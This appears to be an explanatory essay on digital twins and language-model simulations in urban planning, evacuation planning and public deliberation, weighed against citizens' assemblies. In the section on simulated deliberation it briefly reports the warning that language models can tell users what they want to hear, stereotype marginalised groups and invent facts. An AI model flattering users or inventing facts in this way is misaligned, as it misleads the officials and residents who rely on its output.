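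A digital twin could use language models to simulate residents who read the council's notice, discuss it with their neighbours and go to the retail park instead. Real residents could ask them why. A laser scanner can measure the bakery precisely, but a simulated customer's reasons for no longer shopping there are largely guesswork. If the simulated town looks realistic, people could think those reasons are as reliable as the measurements. Designers could reduce this risk by drawing simulated people as plain outlines and showing how much the results vary between runs.

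### What residents did and what it changed

In Herrenberg, volunteers put up sensors and used a phone app to record their routes, rate public places and report obstacles. Researchers tested nine traffic plans for reducing congestion and pollution in the centre. About 1,000 people saw the digital twin in virtual reality, according to GIM International's *How Digital Twins Can Help Design Cities of the Future*.

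Only 39 people answered the researchers' survey. Nearly all thought virtual models could improve local planning, although some wanted more information about traffic and about parking from Monday to Saturday. Dembski and colleagues warn that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that they had not tested the digital twin in a complete planning process. They do not report that it changed any decision.

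*Right to the digital Twin City?* (2026), a study of a pilot project in Rotterdam, is more critical. Officials there controlled the digital twin's design, limited communication with residents and did not connect the twin to the city's wider decision-making, so even an excellent suggestion from a resident might have had no way into the plan. Poor access to technology, language barriers and distrust of the government also made it harder for residents to take part.

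Residents had much more power in The Hague, where van Leeuwen, Hermans and colleagues (2018) studied the redesign of a public park. The city worked with residents on three designs, and the neighbourhood chose between them in a ballot. Residents could view the designs in virtual reality or in other ways. *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reports that virtual reality made people more engaged and helped them recall more, but did not make their memories more accurate, increase their confidence in the decision or change the result of the ballot, in which 1,302 residents voted. The residents' power came from the design sessions and the vote, so they would have had as much with paper drawings.

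In 1969, Sherry Arnstein proposed a ladder of citizen participation, which ranks ways of involving the public by how much power citizens have. T4R's *Citizens at the Heart of the City*, a blog post about city twins, recommends the ladder for choosing between formats such as surveys and citizens' forums. The Hague's ballot ranks far above Herrenberg's demonstrations on this ladder.

According to DIZH's *Project closure* (2026), a Zurich project built four versions of a planned street, in virtual reality or on a desktop screen, and with or without interaction, and tested them in four schools. The interactive virtual-reality version did most to increase interest in sustainable urban planning and positive attitudes towards it, but these results don't show whether people understood the plan better. Users could plant trees and add cycle parking and green space, but they may have had no way to add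 more car parking.

Larger projects have not settled whether residents' involvement changes plans. Hamburg, Leipzig and Munich spent five years developing digital twins together in Connected Urban Twins, which ended in late 2025 and was the largest of Germany's 73 smart-city model projects. According to the project's report, *Projektbericht CUT*, digital tools let more people in Leipzig contribute their views to planning. That is worthwhile, but this is a self-assessment, and a council can collect more views without acting on them.

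Reviews of the field suggest that such projects rarely influence official plans. Azadi and colleagues found that most prototypes were small laboratory tests that the public could not use. In *Towards Perception-Oriented Digital Participation in Urban Planning*, Berkemeier, Hoffmann and Bullinger (2026) reviewed 52 studies and found that virtual reality and similar tools are still pilots with a marginal role in formal planning. They also report that people in virtual environments underestimate vehicle speeds and take more risks when crossing the road. If the council showed residents a one-way street in virtual reality, the residents might think it safer than it would be.

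Residents who dispute a twin's results may also find it hard to test their own assumptions. *The Urban Model Platform* (2025) points out that many twins keep their simulations inside proprietary software, which makes it hard to run a rival model. It presents an open platform developed with the city of Hamburg. With such a platform, the shopkeepers could combine the council's map and traffic counts with their own estimate of how many drivers would stay away. But *Small Towns, Big Questions* (2025) notes that small towns often lack the data and infrastructure for a full twin.

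Rival models become harder to build as digital twins get larger. The European Union's Destination Earth programme aims to model the whole planet, which few critics could afford to do themselves. Saltelli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Digital Twins of the Earth Between Vision and Fiction* that models shift power towards those who use them.

### Planning an evacuation with 13,000 agents

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with five members of a university's emergency team. In the first simulation, 100 agents discussed a lockdown announcement online. The team members were worried about misinformation but distrusted the results, because they had no record of private chats in past emergencies to compare them with. The researchers therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the university's graduation ceremony,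 because they could watch the real ceremony.

An early version with 500 agents left out important details. All the agents moved at the same speed, which led one official to ask about people with disabilities who might need a ramp. Another pointed out that graduates would look for their families, which nobody had mentioned when the researchers first asked what the simulation should include. The researchers then recorded the real ceremony and found that more than half the attendees were family or friends. Their final version had about 13,000 agents. A language model, GPT-4.1, chose where each agent headed and what it told others, while hand-written rules controlled how the agents moved through the crowd.

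An ordinary exit took about 20 minutes in the simulation, as it had in reality, and the officials came to trust the simulation enough to try emergencies. The officials had considered moving the volunteers who direct the crowd, but doing so in the simulation made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner reduced the time for 80% of the agents to leave in severe weather by 23%.

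The officials sent the proposal for a new exit for a feasibility review. They adopted two other proposals, one to use different procedures for different emergencies and one to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones. They had already used recordings of an earlier version in training.

The simulation influenced what the officials did, but this does not show that it made anyone safer. It matched how people left calmly, which is weak evidence of how they would behave during a bomb threat, when fear could change their response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed people under threat and did not test whether the changes improved safety. They also leave a comparison with traditional agent-based models to future research, so the new exit might have looked just as good in a simulation that used only hand-written rules.

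One official told the researchers that "our policy is the same", meaning the team's goal had always been to protect life and property. The team used the simulation to find better ways to pursue that goal, not to choose it. Nearly everyone wants a faster evacuation, so if the 23% improvement is real, it settles much of the argument. Residents of the car-free town have no such agreement, because they differ on how much quiet matters compared with trade.

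Li and colleagues think simulations are most useful when officials can regularly observe a similar event and have the authority to make changes. If the town already closes its street on market days, the council could start by checking whether a simulation correctly predicts the number of visitors on those days. It should also show early versions to residents and ask what is missing. The university team worked mainly with officials, but the tenant who works nights may notice mistakes that councillors would miss.

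### Simulated deliberation

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) proposes simulating the public's discussion itself. A user asks a language model to create ten personas with different stakes in an issue, then asks which views are missing. The model divides the personas into groups and writes their discussions of the values at stake and the possible policies. It then lists policies with the arguments for and against each.

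One use of simulations is to train facilitators, the people who run public discussions. A trainee could read a simulated discussion as it appears, interrupt when one persona dominates, and see how the others respond. The trainee could then replay the discussion, try something else, and review both attempts with an experienced facilitator. The idea is promising, but simulated people can reach agreement too easily. Practising on personas that give up their positions at the first objection would be poor preparation for meeting people who don't. Researchers should test whether trainees who practise this way do better with real groups than trainees who practise on one another.

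Simulations could also give quick advice in an emergency. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official who wants public comments on the response to a new virus within 72 hours. A language model could write a deliberation about travel, quarantine and vaccines in minutes, and the official could send a five-page summary to the communities affected. Oregon's citizens' assembly on recovery from Covid-19 met in July and August 2020, months after the pandemic arrived, even though its organisers worked quickly. A summary could help people respond in time, but it would also influence what they discussed. If it left out childcare for night workers, people with only a day or two to reply might overlook it too.

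Rountree and Gastil warn that language models can favour the views of wealthier people, stereotype marginalised groups, invent facts and tell users what they want to hear. A simulation might also reveal private information from the model's training data. Rountree and Gastil want organisers to disclose the model, the prompts and how many times they ran the simulation. They think simulations should support human judgement, and that officials should not use them to avoid engaging marginalised communities. But they also suggest that local governments short of money could replace an advisory assembly, and so a public discussion, with a simulation.

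*Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, proposes using simulations to compare designs for deliberative bodies, such as different ways of selecting participants. A council could use the results to plan a real assembly, but the assembly would still have to reach its own conclusions.

### What a citizens' assembly provides

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the public, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Suppose 50 residents spend three weekends considering the street closure. They recommend closing the street, letting vans in until ten and running more buses, and a simulation with 50 personas recommends the same plan. The council would still have good reasons to give the assembly's recommendation more weight.

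The real baker can accept the compromise, refuse it, or accept it only if the buses start first, but her persona's agreement commits nobody. The assembly's members cannot consent for the whole town either, so the council still needs to hold a vote, but each member had the chance to refuse for themselves.

Residents can also ask an assembly member why she changed her mind, and she may keep meeting them in the shops for years. They can't vote her out, so elected councillors should remain responsible for the final decision. A persona can generate an explanation, but it doesn't have to live with the consequences. If the plan fails, councillors may find it easier to blame the software than to defend their own judgement.

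Taking part in an assembly can change the people who will live with the result. Rountree and Gastil cite research showing that deliberation can increase people's knowledge of an issue, their trust in politics and their concern for the public good. They accept that a simulation without human participants cannot do this. A speaker in a transcript published by SayIt compares leaving deliberation to simulated people to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. That is a good objection to replacing an assembly with a simulation, but a simulation may be enough when a council only needs to find the faults in a draft bus timetable.

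Assemblies have limits too. In a town with 10,000 households, most residents would only hear about a fifty-person assembly's recommendation afterwards. Whether they trust it will depend partly on how the council chose the members and what it does with their advice.

### The missing comparison

Hausladen and colleagues came closest to testing whether a city twin helps people decide. They asked 200 people, recruited online and mostly living in Britain, to imagine a city that planned to remove parking from a street and add bike lanes, benches and greenery, based on a real plan in Lausanne. About half of them, chosen at random, watched narrated 360-degree videos that linked each fact to a place along the street and were made with a twin of Lausanne's centre. The rest read the same facts beside still images. Everyone could then question two chatbots before voting, one that discussed the facts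 and one that encouraged reflection.

| | Video | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of what people wrote from memory | 22.3 words | 15.9 words |
| Gave the city positive feedback | 68% | 53% |
| Approved the plan | 97% | 95% |

People who watched the video remembered more than those who read the text, including more of the figures. But nearly everyone approved the plan, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on votes. Remembering more about a plan also doesn't ensure that people give enough weight to its costs, and the video may have changed what they paid attention to. When recalling the section on trees, readers were more likely to mention the lost parking, while viewers focused more on environmental benefits.

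The videos and text gave no costs or timetable because the researchers modelled them on official documents that gave none. When participants talked to the factual chatbot, 36% asked about the cost and 15% asked how long the work would take. A council could run this kind of test before a consultation to find out what its leaflet leaves out.

The experiment compared two ways of presenting a plan, and participants never discussed the plan with one another. They also had nothing at stake, whereas comments under news articles about the real plan in Lausanne were mostly hostile. The researchers tested memory only once, straight after the presentation. They cite an earlier study of a chatbot for ballot measures in which people's knowledge gains had disappeared a week later.

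No published trial seems to have compared the same deliberation with and without a simulation. To run such a trial, a council could randomly divide 200 residents into 20 groups and give every group the same facilitator, time and forecasts. Ten groups would explore the forecasts in a simulation, and the other ten would read them in a printed table. If only the simulation groups had the forecasts, researchers could not tell whether the simulation itself had helped or just the extra information.

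Before and after the discussions, residents would estimate the effects on traffic and takings and say which plan they preferred. The researchers could compare these estimates with the best forecasts immediately, and with the actual figures a year after the council acted. They should also record whether each group thought of new options, and ask residents later whether they still supported their choice.

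The trial would need extra people because members of a group influence one another's answers. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2 between members' answers, 200 residents provide only as much information as about 71 people answering independently (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)). Several towns could run the trial together to get a clearer result. If groups with the printed table did just as well, the councils could spend the money for the simulation on inviting more residents.
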